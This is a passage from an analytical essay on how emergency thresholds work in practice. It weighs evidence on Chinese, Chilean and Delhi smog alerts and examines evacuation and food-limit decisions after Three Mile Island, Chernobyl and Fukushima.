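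In *Significant benefits of pollution alerts for cleaner air and better health*, Dai, Qian and colleagues (2026) instead compared the air in each of 57 cities with a prediction for the same city. For each city, they trained a machine-learning model on days without an alert between 2018 and 2022, leaving out the day before each alert and the three days after it. The model predicts a day's pollution from the date and the weather, including wind, temperature, rain and the depth of the layer of air in which pollution mixes. They then used it to predict pollution on the alert days.

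A model trained only on cleaner days tends to predict too little on the worst ones. To correct for this, Dai and colleagues went back to 2013–2016, when alerts were rare. They removed the most polluted winter days, in the same proportion as alerts had removed days from the later data, and trained a model on the rest. Then they compared its predictions for the missing days with the actual readings. The effect of an alert is

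$$O - kP$$

where *O* is the reading on the alert day, *P* is the model's prediction, and *k* is the ratio of readings to predictions on the missing days of 2013–2016.

Particles fell by 20–40%, depending on the city, and nitrogen dioxide by 5–25%. On average, PM2.5 was 38% (44 micrograms per cubic metre) lower than predicted, which implies about 72 micrograms with the alert and 117 without it. Residents would still have seen smog, because 72 micrograms is almost five times the World Health Organization's daily guideline.

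The pollutants that fell were mostly those from sources the alerts restrict. PM2.5 fell by 49 micrograms in Hebei, where heavy industry has to cut output, and by 30 in Beijing, which has less heavy industry. Nitrogen dioxide, much of which comes from traffic, fell by about 25% in Beijing, where alerts take cars off the road, and by less than 18% in most other cities. Sulphur dioxide barely changed in most places, probably because permanent controls had already cut it. These differences are decent evidence that the alerts reduced pollution, because an error in how the model accounts for wind should affect the estimates for all the pollutants in a similar way.

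Dai and colleagues calculated the estimate of about 54,000 avoided deaths from a formula rather than from death records. They assumed, from earlier research, that deaths rise by 0.65% for every extra 10 micrograms of PM2.5 per cubic metre, so a cut of 44 micrograms means about 2.9% fewer deaths on an alert day. Their margin of ±6,000 reflects only uncertainty about the normal death rate. The 0.65% figure is also uncertain, with a range of 0.44% to 0.86%. Across that range, the total could be anywhere from about 37,000 to 71,000, even if the 44 micrograms were exactly right.

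Red alerts did not cut pollution measurably more than orange ones. Dai and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a red alert usually follows an orange one, when the largest sources have already cut back, and partly because local governments may enforce both tiers in the same way. They also cite research showing that emergency measures take 48 to 72 hours to reach full effect. If that holds in Delhi, CAQM's 40-hour wait in November 2024 delayed the full effect of Stage III until about four days after the reading of 418.

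### Testing the weather assumption

These results depend on the prediction of 117 micrograms. The prediction would have to be 62% too high for the alerts to have had no effect. An error that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one is easy to imagine. The inputs that Dai and colleagues list don't include humidity, which helps haze form, or pollution levels upwind.

They tested the correction by deriving it from 2013–14 data and applying it to the most polluted days of 2015–16. The predictions came within 10% of the readings in most cities and were slightly too low, which would understate the benefit. But that test spans two years, and they applied the correction to data from as late as 2022, after many homes had switched to cleaner heating fuels.

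The choice of days for the correction is a more serious problem. They picked days in 2013–2016 because the readings were high, whereas cities call alerts because forecasters expect high readings. Suppose that one kind of stagnant winter weather brings 100 micrograms on average, but 70 on some days and 130 on others, for reasons the model can't capture. The correction would be based on the 130-microgram days, so the model would predict 130 whenever that weather returned. Readings would still average 100, so alerts that did nothing would seem to have cut pollution by 23%. The test on 2015–16 can't reveal this error, because it also used days picked for their high readings.

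Some errors would go the other way. About 30 northern cities called orange or red alerts in early December 2016, which falls within the reference years. If those alerts worked, they made the correction too small. False readings could also matter, because an understated figure on a smoggy day looks like a successful alert. But the excess of suspicious hours that Turiel and Kaufmann found at Chinese stations was far too small to produce a fall of 38%.

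Dai and colleagues report that earlier studies of Beijing's first red alert found that PM2.5 fell by 10–20%. The alerts in northern China probably reduced air pollution, but by less than 38%.

### Days on either side of a threshold

Researchers can use an alert's threshold to estimate its effect without predicting the weather. If an alert requires a pollution forecast above 200, a day forecast at 202 gets one and a day forecast at 198 doesn't, although conditions on the two days are nearly the same. If air quality then differs clearly between such days, the alert is the likely reason. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

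Researchers at EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, are using this method in China, where each city has a prepared list of firms that must cut output at each tier. They are also comparing places just inside and just outside city boundaries. EPIC's description of the project gives no results. Dai and colleagues cite a study of Toronto's alerts, which tested the effect of warnings rather than factory closures. It found 25% fewer emergency visits for asthma and no significant change in deaths from heart or lung disease.

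*A review of spatial causal inference methods for environmental and epidemiological applications* (2020) explains that the design works only if cases just above and just below the threshold are alike in everything except the treatment. Officials break that condition if they alter forecasts to avoid alerts. Suppose unaltered forecasts would put 20 days just below the threshold and 20 just above, and each group would average 150 micrograms without an alert. Of the 20 days above, ten are windier and would average 130, while the other ten would average 170. Officials lower the forecasts for the ten windier days, so only the other ten get an alert. If the alert cuts pollution by 15 micrograms, those ten days average 155. The 30 days without an alert average 143, so the alerts appear to have raised pollution even though they reduced it.

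If officials instead lower the forecasts when factories are busiest, the alert will look more effective than it is. A surplus of forecasts just under the threshold would reveal this manipulation, as a similar surplus did with China's blue-sky days, but only if there are enough days of data to detect it. EPIC's comparison at city boundaries is less vulnerable to manipulated forecasts, though wind carries pollution across those boundaries.

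### Two answers from Santiago

Santiago lies in a basin below the Andes, where cold winter air traps smoke and exhaust. Its smog plan has three tiers (alert, pre-emergency and emergency), which begin at about 195, 240 and 330 micrograms of PM10 per cubic metre. Mullins (2015), in *The Regulation and Health Effects of Air Pollution*, counts 148 days before 1997 that were polluted enough for at least a pre-emergency. Officials declared one on fewer than 40% of those days, but they did so on nearly all such days after the government adopted a new clean-air plan in 1997.

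*Effects of Short-Term Measures to Curb Air Pollution* (Mullins and Bharadwaj, 2015) uses the neglected years before 1997 as a comparison. It matches 34 later declarations, each with no other declaration within five days, to days in those years with similar pollution and weather beforehand. Officials declare emergencies when pollution peaks, and peaks fall anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the measures' effect. The matched days had the same kind of peak, so they show how much of the fall would have happened without the measures.

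PM10 was 22.5 micrograms per cubic metre (17%) lower than expected on the day of the declaration, and 37 micrograms lower the day after. Within three days of the declaration, about 15 fewer people over 64 had died than expected from the comparison, in a city where about 65 people of that age died each day. This effect is larger than American research on particles would suggest. Some people may have stayed indoors after the warning. Deaths from respiratory disease, where the benefit should be clearest, did not clearly fall.

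Mullins and Bharadwaj matched the weather before each declaration but not on the day itself, when the wind was about 11% stronger than on the comparison days. Stronger wind clears smog even without emergency measures. The wind difference could be due to chance, and Mullins notes that the results barely changed when that day's weather was included. Troncoso and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of environmental alerts and pre-emergencies on pollutant concentrations in Santiago, Chile*, had also found lower particle levels, but Mullins objects that they didn't allow for the natural fall after a peak.

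Dominguez, Hoffmann and Medina-Pulido (2025), in *The Impacts of Air Quality Critical Episodes*, applied the threshold comparison to 2009–2015 and found much less. Officials sometimes declared an alert with the index below the threshold, and when the previous day's index passed it, the chance of a declaration rose by only 29 percentage points. The researchers therefore scaled up the difference in pollution:

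$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{jump in pollution at the threshold}}{\text{jump in the chance of a declaration}}$$

If pollution were 1% lower just above the threshold than just below it, that would imply that a declaration lowers pollution by about 3.4% (1/0.29). The analysis used the previous day's measured index, so officials couldn't move a day across the threshold by adjusting a forecast.

| | Mullins and Bharadwaj | Dominguez and colleagues |
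|---|---|---|
| Declarations studied | 1997–2008 | 2009–2015 |
| Tier | Pre-emergency or emergency | 90% alerts, the lowest tier |
| Compared with | Similar days before 1997 | Days on the other side of the threshold |
| PM10 on the day | 17% lower | 4% lower |
| 95% range | 10% to 25% lower | 10% lower to 3% higher |

Dominguez and colleagues found a statistically significant 9% fall in daytime PM2.5 on one of their citywide measures, but it disappeared when they used the whole year instead of the winter months. They describe their particle estimates as not statistically significant but similar in size to those in Rivera's *Air Quality Warnings and Temporary Driving Bans* (2019), which used the same kind of design.

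The results also varied across the city. At the station in the best-educated neighbourhood, PM2.5 fell by about 20%, while most stations in poorer areas showed no significant change in their daily averages. The station in the least-educated neighbourhood was an exception, with a fall of 8%.

The two studies probably disagree mainly because they cover different tiers. According to Mullins, an alert added only minor driving restrictions and left factories alone, whereas a pre-emergency shut down many of the largest emitters. Differences in method could account for some of the gap, but each estimate could be right for its own tier. This also fits the Chinese result, where a red alert added little to an orange one because industry had already cut back. The most important tier seems to be the one that requires big polluters to stop, and officials lose more of the benefit by missing it than by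 being slow to declare the tier above it.

### Little to go on in Delhi

*Assessing the Effectiveness of Graded Response Action Plan (GRAP)*, a preprint, notes that nobody had yet evaluated Delhi's plan rigorously. The most favourable estimate, from the Indian Institute of Tropical Meteorology and CAQM itself, is that without GRAP the city could have about 60% more hours of "severe" air and 60% to 200% more hours of "severe plus" air (IamRenew, *GRAP has key role in controlling Delhi air pollution*).

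If there would be 60% more severe hours without the plan, then the plan prevents about 37% of the severe hours that would otherwise occur. A modest cut in pollution could achieve this, because many hours are only just above the severe threshold. Such an estimate also depends on how fully agencies carry out the measures, and CAQM's own audit in January 2026 found that they had missed most of the required inspections. CAQM has an obvious interest in the result, though that doesn't make the estimate wrong.

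Singh, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Approach Towards the Implementation and Effectiveness*, compared air quality before, during and after GRAP over three winters. PM2.5 was 40–90 micrograms in the 45 days before the plan came into force and 130–230 while it applied. Because GRAP applies in the season when the air is worst, these figures can't separate the plan's effect from the season's, so they can't support the researchers' conclusion that the plan reduces extreme peaks.

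It is similarly hard to show that GRAP doesn't work. ThePrint reports that researchers from Harvard and two Indian organisations, who linked daily PM2.5 to deaths in Delhi, judged the plan ineffective. That link shows that the air stayed dangerous under GRAP, but not how dangerous it would have been without the plan. Dai and colleagues cite more direct evidence against one measure, an analysis that found no significant drop in particles from Delhi's alternate-day driving scheme. That result is little guide to whether closing stone crushers or keeping out trucks works.

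Delhi's measures may well achieve less than Hebei's, because enforcement is weaker and much of the autumn smoke comes from farmers burning crop stubble, which a ban on building work in the city cannot stop. There is no sound estimate for Delhi, so nobody can say how much of any difference comes from enforcement and how much from the sources of the smog.

In The Week's *GRAP treats symptoms not causes of Delhi air pollution* (2026), the environmental analyst Sunil Dahiya pointed out that no mechanism tracks whether the measures reduce emissions across the region. CAQM could start by recording which sites, factories and trucks stopped. Until it has those records, it will have to defend each closure to builders and hauliers who know what the closure cost them, without being able to show how much it reduced pollution.

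## What the inquiries into Three Mile Island and Chernobyl found

Serious reactor accidents are too rare for the statistical tests that researchers have used on smog alerts, so most of the evidence on nuclear triggers comes from inquiries. Investigators can question the people involved and reconstruct events almost minute by minute. But they judge decisions knowing how the accident ended, and some of them work for an organisation with interests to protect. They also study only the cases that went badly, so their findings can't show how often operators elsewhere declared an emergency on time.

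Staff at Three Mile Island declared an emergency late because the operators misunderstood what the reactor was doing. At Chernobyl, officials mostly followed their evacuation rule, which allowed high levels of radiation.

### Three hours without a declaration

At about 4 am on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open in Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water began to escape. Emergency pumps started automatically two minutes later. A light in the control room seemed to show that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Another instrument suggested that the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency flow. They didn't stop the leak until 6:22, and by then the top of the core was out of the water and overheating.

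Three Mile Island already had a graded emergency plan. Its supervisors declared a site emergency at 6:56, nearly three hours after the accident began, when radiation alarms had sounded in several places. They declared a general emergency at 7:24, nearly three and a half hours after the accident began, when a monitor inside the containment building gave a very high reading.

Political pressure does not explain those hours well. The operators had no reason to declare an emergency they didn't know they had, and their mistake was damaging their own reactor. There is more doubt about what managers told outsiders later that day. The NRC's investigators concluded that nobody had deliberately withheld information from the state. The majority staff of a House of Representatives committee found that managers had failed to pass on information they knew showed how serious the situation was. Both had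 access to much the same testimony but reached different conclusions, so the timeline is more certain than any claim about motives.

### The evacuation advice of 30 March

Two days later, officials nearly made the opposite mistake. On the morning of 30 March the plant released some radioactive gas, and a helicopter crew measured 1,200 millirem (12 mSv) an hour just above the plant's vent stack. An official at NRC headquarters near Washington had just estimated that a release could expose people on the ground to 1,200 millirem an hour, so the helicopter's reading seemed to confirm his estimate when it arrived moments later. But the crew had measured the gas before it had dispersed much, and the dose rate on the ground was far lower.

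The EPA's guides at the time called for officials to consider evacuation at a projected dose of 1 to 5 rem. At 1,200 millirem an hour, a person outdoors would receive 1 rem in 50 minutes. At about 9:15 am, an NRC official telephoned the state's emergency agency and recommended evacuating people up to ten miles away. The threshold was reasonable and the officials acted quickly, but they relied on an incorrect dose rate.

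Governor Richard Thornburgh checked with Joseph Hendrie, the NRC's chairman, before acting. Hendrie told him that an evacuation wasn't necessary, and Thornburgh asked people within ten miles to stay indoors for the time being. Later that morning Hendrie said that if his wife were pregnant and he had small children in the area, he would get them out, because nobody knew what would happen next. At about 12:30 pm Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave, and closed the schools there.

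Thornburgh based this advice on uncertainty about the reactor and the greater sensitivity of fetuses and young children, not on any threshold. No projected dose had reached the EPA's range. Congressman Bob Carr claimed that Thornburgh had resisted even this step, which the governor's aides denied.

The advice applied to a few thousand people, but about 144,000 living within 15 miles left home. A governor who expects that response has to weigh the burden of a much larger evacuation than the one he is ordering, which means a higher *C* in the earlier model of the hesitant official.

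With hindsight, the whole evacuation looks unnecessary, because even the most exposed residents probably received less than 1 mSv. Thornburgh couldn't have known that on the Friday. The NRC spent much of that weekend worrying, mistakenly, that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode.

### From guidance to a condition of the licence

President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident, chaired by John Kemeny, reported in October 1979. It said that confusion dominated the emergency response. Nearby counties had planned for evacuations of up to five miles, and during the crisis they had to improvise plans for 20 miles, an area with more than 600,000 people. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had never approved Pennsylvania's emergency plan, and the plant could operate without that approval. Kemeny's commission recommended that no new plant should get an operating licence until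 the federal emergency agency had approved the state's plan.

The NRC was already working on the four emergency classes when the Kemeny Commission reported in October 1979. The NRC's record of its reforms lists draft guidelines for emergency action levels from the month before. A federal task force had proposed ten-mile planning zones before the accident. The commission's main contribution was probably to turn such ideas into obligations, which the NRC wrote into its licensing rules in 1980. Ten years after the accident, an NRC review credited the commission's recommendations, along with other studies, with substantial changes in the agency and the industry. The NRC was assessing its own response to criticism, but the change in the licensing rules is easy to verify.

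The new scheme addressed the particular failure of 28 March quite well. The 1980 guidance listed the start of emergency cooling, with water reaching the reactor, as an example of an unusual event. At Three Mile Island that happened at 4:02, and operators could see that the pumps were running without knowing why they had started. Under this guidance, the state could have had a low-level warning almost three hours sooner. It might not have done much with the warning, since an unusual event doesn't require protective action.

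J. Samuel Walker, the NRC's historian, wrote the fullest history of the accident, *Three Mile Island* (2004). He states in the preface that the agency placed no restrictions on the book, which is reassuring, but claims that favour his employer still need independent support.

### Pripyat before the buses came

At 1:23 am on 26 April 1986, an explosion destroyed Unit 4 of the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine. Nearly 50,000 people lived in Pripyat, the town built for the plant's workers. Buses began taking them away at 2 pm the next day, more than 36 hours after the explosion.

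The Soviet Union had criteria for this decision. Ilyin and Pavlovskij's *Radiological consequences of the Chernobyl accident in the Soviet Union* (1987) puts level A at 25 rad of external radiation and level B at 75 rad. (The rad measures the energy that radiation deposits in the body. For these gamma rays, one rad, one rem and one roentgen are roughly equal.) Below level A, officials had no need to disrupt people's normal lives. Between the two levels, they were to decide according to local conditions. At level B, they had to protect the public by sending people indoors at once and evacuating them rapidly "on the basis of the actual situation", so even the upper level left some discretion over whether to evacuate.

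The readings from Pripyat show how far the town was from either level.

| Time | Most streets, roentgens per hour | Kurchatov Street, nearest the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 9 pm, 26 April | 0.014–0.14 in some streets | No separate figure |
| 7 am, 27 April | 0.18–0.30 | 0.18–0.60 |
| End of the evacuation, 5 pm, 27 April | 0.36–0.54 | 0.72–1.0 |

A person who stayed outdoors the whole time, at the highest reading in the table for each period, would have received roughly 14 roentgens by 5 pm on the 27th, a little over half of level A. If the rate had then stayed at one roentgen an hour, that person would have reached 25 roentgens before dawn on the 28th and 75 on the morning of the 30th. Ilyin and Pavlovskij put the highest actual doses at about 10 rad, and those of most residents at 1.5 to 5 rad.

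By this measure, officials followed the rule and even acted early. Ilyin and Pavlovskij say officials based the decision on a forecast that doses might exceed level A, before anyone had received that much.

But officials also used the rule as a reason to wait. On the evening of the 26th, calculations from the readings suggested a dose of about 4.5 roentgens a day. At that rate, residents would have taken more than five days to reach level A and almost 17 to reach level B. Yevgeny Vorobev, the senior medical officer on the government's commission, was reluctant to take responsibility for an evacuation while the dose was below the official 75. Valery Legasov, a chemist on the commission, recalled that the physicists argued for evacuating because conditions could get worse, and that the commission's head, Boris Shcherbina, sided with them late that evening. Conditions did get worse, as the physicists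 had warned they might, and by the next afternoon the rate was two to three times what the calculation had assumed on most streets and up to five times on Kurchatov Street.

Vorobev followed the rule, though he could as fairly be accused of hiding behind it. A dose people have already received is a poor trigger for evacuation because leaving cannot reduce it. The EPA's guides therefore used projected doses, and set them much lower. On Pripyat's worst streets, a person outdoors would have passed the EPA's lower figure of 1 rem within hours of the explosion. At Three Mile Island in 1979, NRC officials recommended an evacuation within about an hour of hearing about a reading of 1.2 rem an hour, which they misinterpreted. Instruments on Kurchatov Street in Pripyat showed only slightly less.

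Ilyin and Pavlovskij describe the Soviet levels as "rather close" to the international recommendations of the time, which is generous. Those recommendations gave a range of 5 to 50 rad for early evacuation. Level A was five times the bottom of that range, and level B was above the top. Both men worked for the Soviet health ministry, and they were defending a system that was partly Ilyin's, since he had helped write a 1969 paper on urgent protective measures that they cite.

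Their account of the first day is also hard to reconcile with others. They say that officials immediately advised people to spend less time outdoors and keep their windows shut, and distributed iodine at children's institutions. But Armen Abagyan, a nuclear engineer who came with the commission, told Shcherbina that children were running about in the streets and people were hanging out their washing. Perhaps the advice reached only some residents. No threshold prevented officials from telling everybody to stay inside. Doing so would have taken little effort, and by Ilyin and Pavlovskij's own figures, staying inside cut the dose by a factor of two to five.

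### Villages and milk

The rule held less well outside Pripyat. People in the villages of Kopachi and Tolsty Les received 30 to 40 rad before they left. Those doses were above level A, where the criteria left the decision to officials. The officials did not order the evacuation of the wider zone until 2 May. Ilyin and Pavlovskij say the constantly changing radiation made it impossible to keep everyone below level A.

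Milk is the clearest case of a crossed threshold. Radioactive iodine falls on pasture, passes into cows' milk and collects in the thyroid gland, especially in children. The criteria set level A for milk at 3,700 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) per litre and level B at 37,000. At level B, officials were supposed to ban or limit contaminated food. Milk in parts of Belarus, Ukraine and Russia reached 40,000 to 400,000 becquerels per litre, above level B even at the low end.

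Ilyin and Pavlovskij report that limits on milk came immediately after the accident, but the earliest food standards they date are from 8 May. Iodine-131 had appeared in milk within two or three days of the accident. It loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so about two-thirds of what fell on 26 April had decayed by 8 May. Standards for food sold in shops also did little for families who kept their own cow. Belarus, Russia and Ukraine registered some 3,000 cases of thyroid cancer in the 1990s, with children the worst affected, and contaminated milk was the main source of the radiation dose. An evacuation rule based on external radiation would have missed most of this harm even if officials had applied it perfectly.

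### The 35 rem limit

By 1988 the question was who could stay on contaminated land. The government had set temporary dose limits of 10 rem for the first year, 3 for 1987 and 2.5 for 1988. Soviet radiation specialists led by Ilyin now proposed a permanent limit of 35 rem (350 mSv) over a 70-year lifetime, to apply from 1990. Only people likely to exceed it would have to move.

Filyushkin (1991) put the resulting risk to an individual at around one in 10,000 a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the person would lose by moving. This was difficult to argue in public because Soviet health doctrine had rejected the idea of "socially acceptable risk" and treated limits as the level below which exposure does no harm. There is probably no such level for cancer from radiation. Officials had taught people that exposure below a limit was safe, and were now asking them to accept a limit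 that carried a small risk of death.

The Soviet authorities had lost much of their credibility. Detailed maps of the contamination became public only in 1989, the year of the first competitive Soviet elections in decades. Malko writes in *Social Aspects of the Chernobyl Activity in Belarus* that the authorities had known how serious the situation was. Scientists and politicians in Belarus and Ukraine attacked the 35 rem limit, and the government never brought it into force.

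According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Soviet government asked it in October 1989 for outside experts to assess the Soviet concept for living safely in the affected areas. These areas contained some 2,700 settlements and about a million people (IAEA, 1991). In May 1991 the experts concluded that relocation should have been less extensive, if anything.

By then lawmakers were going the other way. Ukraine's law of February 1991 required resettlement where the dose from the accident could exceed 5 mSv a year, and entitled people to help with moving where it could exceed 1 mSv. Belarus, Russia and the Soviet Union passed their own laws that year.

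At 5 mSv a year, Ukraine was requiring people to leave places where their future dose would be half the proposed limit of 350 mSv over 70 years, or lower. Although that limit averages 5 mSv a year, the yearly dose falls over time because caesium-137, the main long-lasting contaminant, loses half its radioactivity every 30 years. A lifelong resident of a village at 5 mSv a year in 1991 would therefore receive about 174 mSv over the next 70 years, and less as the caesium sank into the soil.

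It is unclear whether the change was an improvement. The essay *Experience in Coping with Effects of Radiation Accidents* blames local authorities and politicians for dramatising the situation, for motives ranging from winning more state compensation to getting public attention, though it allows that they seemed sincere. It sides with the specialists and complains that politicians were reluctant to get official data from them. The IAEA also had an interest, because it exists partly to promote nuclear power. Its experts reported no clear health effects from radiation among the people they examined, but in 1992 doctors in Belarus described a sharp rise in childhood thyroid cancer. The doctors' report damaged trust in the experts more than it weakened their case against relocation, because the iodine had done its harm in 1986 and moving people in 1991 couldn't reverse it.

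### Reindeer in Norway

Fallout from Chernobyl also reached Norway, where reindeer eat lichen that absorbs caesium straight from air and rain. In the summer of 1986 the authorities set a limit of 600 becquerels of caesium per kilogram for most foods. Much of the reindeer meat from the worst-hit areas was far above that limit. In November they raised the limit for reindeer meat to 6,000, largely to protect the livelihood and culture of the Sami, the indigenous people who herd the animals.

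The authorities had a reasonable case for raising the limit tenfold a few months after the accident, although it looks like erosion. Somebody who ate half a kilo of reindeer a year, all of it at the new limit, would get a trivial dose of about 0.04 mSv. A herder who ate 100 kilos would get about 8 mSv, more than the level at which Ukraine later required people to move. The limit applied only to meat for sale, so herding families needed separate protection. The authorities gave them dietary advice, paid for clean fodder before slaughter and tested live animals. In 1994 they cut the limit to 3,000.

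Norway did fairly well on the test of replacement, because other measures made up for some of the protection lost by raising the limit. The Soviet Union moved in the opposite direction, toward stricter limits, under pressure that was at least as political. One difference was who would pay for a strict limit. In Norway it would have imposed visible losses on a small group, whereas in Ukraine or Belarus it promised compensation and new housing. When local politicians there began to demand a strict limit, they could still expect Moscow to pay much of the bill.

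## What the Fukushima inquiries found about limits changed during the accident

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and a tsunami about 14 metres high knocked out the power at Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant on Japan's north-east coast. Over the next few days the cores of three reactors melted. Japanese officials ordered the nearest residents to leave before any large release of radioactive material, which Soviet officials had not managed at Chernobyl. But they made little use of the radiation thresholds in their own emergency plan, and they changed several other limits during the accident.

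Four main inquiries examined the response: one for Japan's parliament, one for its government, one by a private foundation and one by the IAEA. The government's investigation committee traced the changes to the limits almost hour by hour, in a chapter published as the Cabinet Secretariat's *Emergency Response Measures Primarily Implemented outside the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station*.

### The plan before March 2011

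Japanese law had triggers based on the state of the plant, much like American emergency action levels. An operator that lost all alternating-current power had to notify the government, and if emergency cooling also failed, the prime minister had to declare a nuclear emergency immediately. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant, sent its first notice at 15:42, six minutes after the wave struck, and its second at 16:45. Prime Minister Naoto Kan declared the emergency at 19:03, by which time the fuel in Unit 1 was probably out of the water. In *Lessons Learned in Protection of the Public for the Accident*, Callen and Homma attribute the delay in instructing the public to a procedure that needed several approvals and to the time officials spent deciding what people should do.

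Decisions about protecting the public were supposed to depend on forecast doses. The Nuclear Safety Commission, which advised the government, called for people to stay indoors at a projected dose of 10 to 50 mSv, and to evacuate or move into a concrete building above 50 mSv. Its threshold for iodine tablets, which keep radioactive iodine out of the thyroid, was a projected dose of 100 mSv to an infant's thyroid. A computer system called SPEEDI would forecast doses from the weather, the terrain and an estimate of the reactor's releases, which a second system connected to the plant's instruments would supply. Slides from NERIS (2012), a European network on nuclear emergencies, describe officials comparing these forecasts with the dose guides in Japanese exercises. The government committee's interim report, also from the Cabinet Secretariat, says that a 2008 drill in Fukushima included SPEEDI.

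The planning zone extended 8 to 10 kilometres from a plant. According to the National Research Council, the commission based this distance in its 2007 guide on a release it thought could not happen, and said nobody farther out would need to shelter or leave.

The data feed from the plant failed on the first afternoon. Its relay was in a building without an emergency generator. In November 2010 workers had found that the cable to the relay's backup battery was too short, and nobody had fixed it. Even with a longer cable, the battery might have lasted only two hours, and the government's own data line also failed that afternoon. SPEEDI kept running, but without a release estimate it could predict only where a plume would drift, so officials had no forecast doses to compare with the guides.

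### From 2 kilometres to 30

| Date and time, 2011 | Order | Main basis | Relation to the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March, 20:50 | Evacuate to 2 km (from the prefecture) | The radius used in local drills | Improvised, with no specific legal basis |
| 11 March, 21:23 | Evacuate to 3 km, shelter to 10 km | Loss of cooling; a possible release of steam | Within the planning zone, but outside the procedure |
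| 12 March, 05:44 | Evacuate to 10 km | Rising pressure in Unit 1 | The whole planning zone |
| 12 March, 18:25 | Evacuate to 20 km | Explosion at Unit 1 | Improvised |
| 15 March, 11:00 | Shelter from 20 to 30 km | Explosions at Units 3 and 4 | Improvised |
| 25 March | Leave voluntarily from 20 to 30 km | Prolonged sheltering, with shops closed | Improvised |
| 22 April | Relocate within a month from listed areas beyond 20 km | 20 mSv in a year | A criterion set on 11 April |

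The government's manual assigned a local headquarters to draft evacuation orders, with a ministry as the fallback. The local headquarters had no electricity and poor communications, and ministers in Tokyo bypassed the fallback as well. They chose an evacuation radius of 3 kilometres partly because international guidance suggested a precautionary zone of that size, and partly because evacuating a larger area might have trapped the nearest residents in traffic.

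The 20-kilometre order went beyond anything in the plan. Ministers knew there had been an explosion at Unit 1 but did not know what had exploded. Kan also thought that pumping seawater into the reactor might restart the nuclear chain reaction, and the safety commission's chairman had not ruled this out.

On 15 March ministers considered evacuating out to 30 kilometres but told residents to stay indoors instead. They thought an evacuation would mean moving some 150,000 more people over several days, and that a massive release might catch them on the road. The National Research Council puts the population between 20 and 30 kilometres at about 60,000, so the evacuation might have been more manageable than ministers believed. Callen and Homma say that sheltering should last a day or two. At Fukushima it lasted ten, and many people left without waiting for advice. In the voluntary evacuation that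 followed, each household had to judge the danger for itself.

Even so, the improvised orders probably protected people better than the plan would have. Callen and Homma argue that once fuel is damaged, nobody can predict when the containment will fail or how much will escape, so waiting for a dose forecast may mean waiting until people have been exposed. The orders were based on the condition of the plant, an approach Japan later wrote into its rules. The National Research Council cites a United Nations estimate that evacuation cut doses by up to a factor of ten. Doses were also lower because the wind happened to carry about 80% of the radioactive material out over the Pacific.

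### The forecasts that stayed in the office

The government committee compared each evacuation order with the SPEEDI forecast for the same hours, because many people in Japan had come to believe that SPEEDI could have kept evacuees out of the plume and that officials had hidden its results. From the evening of 11 March until noon the next day, the forecasts showed any release drifting out to sea, so they gave no reason to change the 3- and 10-kilometre orders.

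The maps would have been useful on 15 March. From 13:00 until the early hours of the 16th, they showed the plume moving west to north-west. Residents of Minamisoma were leaving for Iitate and Kawamata, and the town of Namie was moving its people to Nihonmatsu. The committee concluded that those who set out at around 15:00 probably travelled in the same direction as the plume. With a warning two hours earlier, they could have gone another way or stayed indoors.

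The complaint about SPEEDI is fair for the afternoon of 15 March, though not for the first two days. Callen and Homma defend the officials by explaining that the map that caused the outcry, released on 23 March, was dated 12 March but the safety commission had calculated it afterwards from measurements. Nobody could have used it during the first evacuations. This is a good defence as far as the map is concerned, but the hourly forecasts of direction did exist at the time, and several agencies received them.

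The evidence on why officials didn't publish the forecasts is mixed. Before dawn on 12 March, the nuclear regulator sent an early result to the prime minister's office with a note calling it unreliable, and staff there did not show it to Kan. The committee's interim report quoted an official at a later meeting as saying that publication could cause unnecessary confusion. The final report withdrew the quotation because others at the meeting had effectively denied that the official said it. But by mid-April the agencies had nearly agreed to withhold forecasts based on assumed releases, saying they would confuse people. Chief Cabinet Secretary Yukio Edano overruled them on 25 April and had everything published.

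### Two months in the north-west

The slowest decision concerned places where the danger was easy to measure. On the evening of 15 March, a monitoring car in Namie, more than 20 kilometres from the plant, recorded 0.33 millisieverts (mSv) an hour. At that rate, a person outdoors would receive 20 mSv in about 60 hours. American aircraft mapped the contamination from 17 March, and the education ministry had the results by the 20th. The safety commission, which was responsible for evaluating such data, had not received them by the 21st.

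On 23 March the commission estimated that infants in some areas outside the evacuation zone could receive high thyroid doses. The estimate assumed that a child stayed outdoors 24 hours a day, so Kan and his advisers decided not to extend the zone and asked for measurements first. Staff checked children in Iwaki, Kawamata and Iitate and found nobody above the screening level. On 30 March the IAEA told Japan that soil in Iitate exceeded one of its criteria for evacuation, equivalent to 100 mSv in seven days. The government set its 20 mSv criterion on 11 April and listed the areas on 22 April. Residents began to move on 15 May, two months after the first high readings.

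Callen and Homma give three reasons for the delay: Japan had not set a level for contaminated ground in advance, local governments feared alarming people, and officials spent time consulting those governments. The dose guides were for a passing plume and did not cover radioactive material that had already settled. The effect was the same as invoking a threshold late, but the threshold officials should have applied did not exist until a month after the accident began.

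The delay seems to have exposed people to less radiation than the IAEA's warning implied. Some people received more than 20 mSv, but few came near 100. Even at 330 microsieverts an hour, a week spent entirely outdoors would give a dose of about 55 mSv. The National Research Council reports estimates of 10 to 50 mSv over the whole first year for the most exposed people in Namie and Iitate. The prefecture estimated external doses over the first four months for 24,309 residents who did not work with radiation. Of these, 99 had received 10 mSv or more, and the highest estimate was about 25 mSv.

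### Iodine tablets

Iodine tablets have to be taken before exposure or within an hour or two of it. There were stocks within 10 kilometres of the plant, but officials had not handed them out in advance, and local staff were waiting for national advice.

On 13 March the safety commission faxed a recommendation to give iodine tablets to anyone whose body contamination exceeded 10,000 counts per minute on a survey meter. A liaison official received the fax, but the medical team that should have acted on it apparently never saw it. On 15 March the national headquarters faxed advice to give tablets to hospital patients still inside the zone. The local headquarters was moving offices when the fax arrived, and staff found it that evening. The general instruction came on 16 March, after the evacuation was over and about half of the radioactive iodine had escaped. By then four towns had distributed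 tablets on their own, and two of them had told residents to take them.

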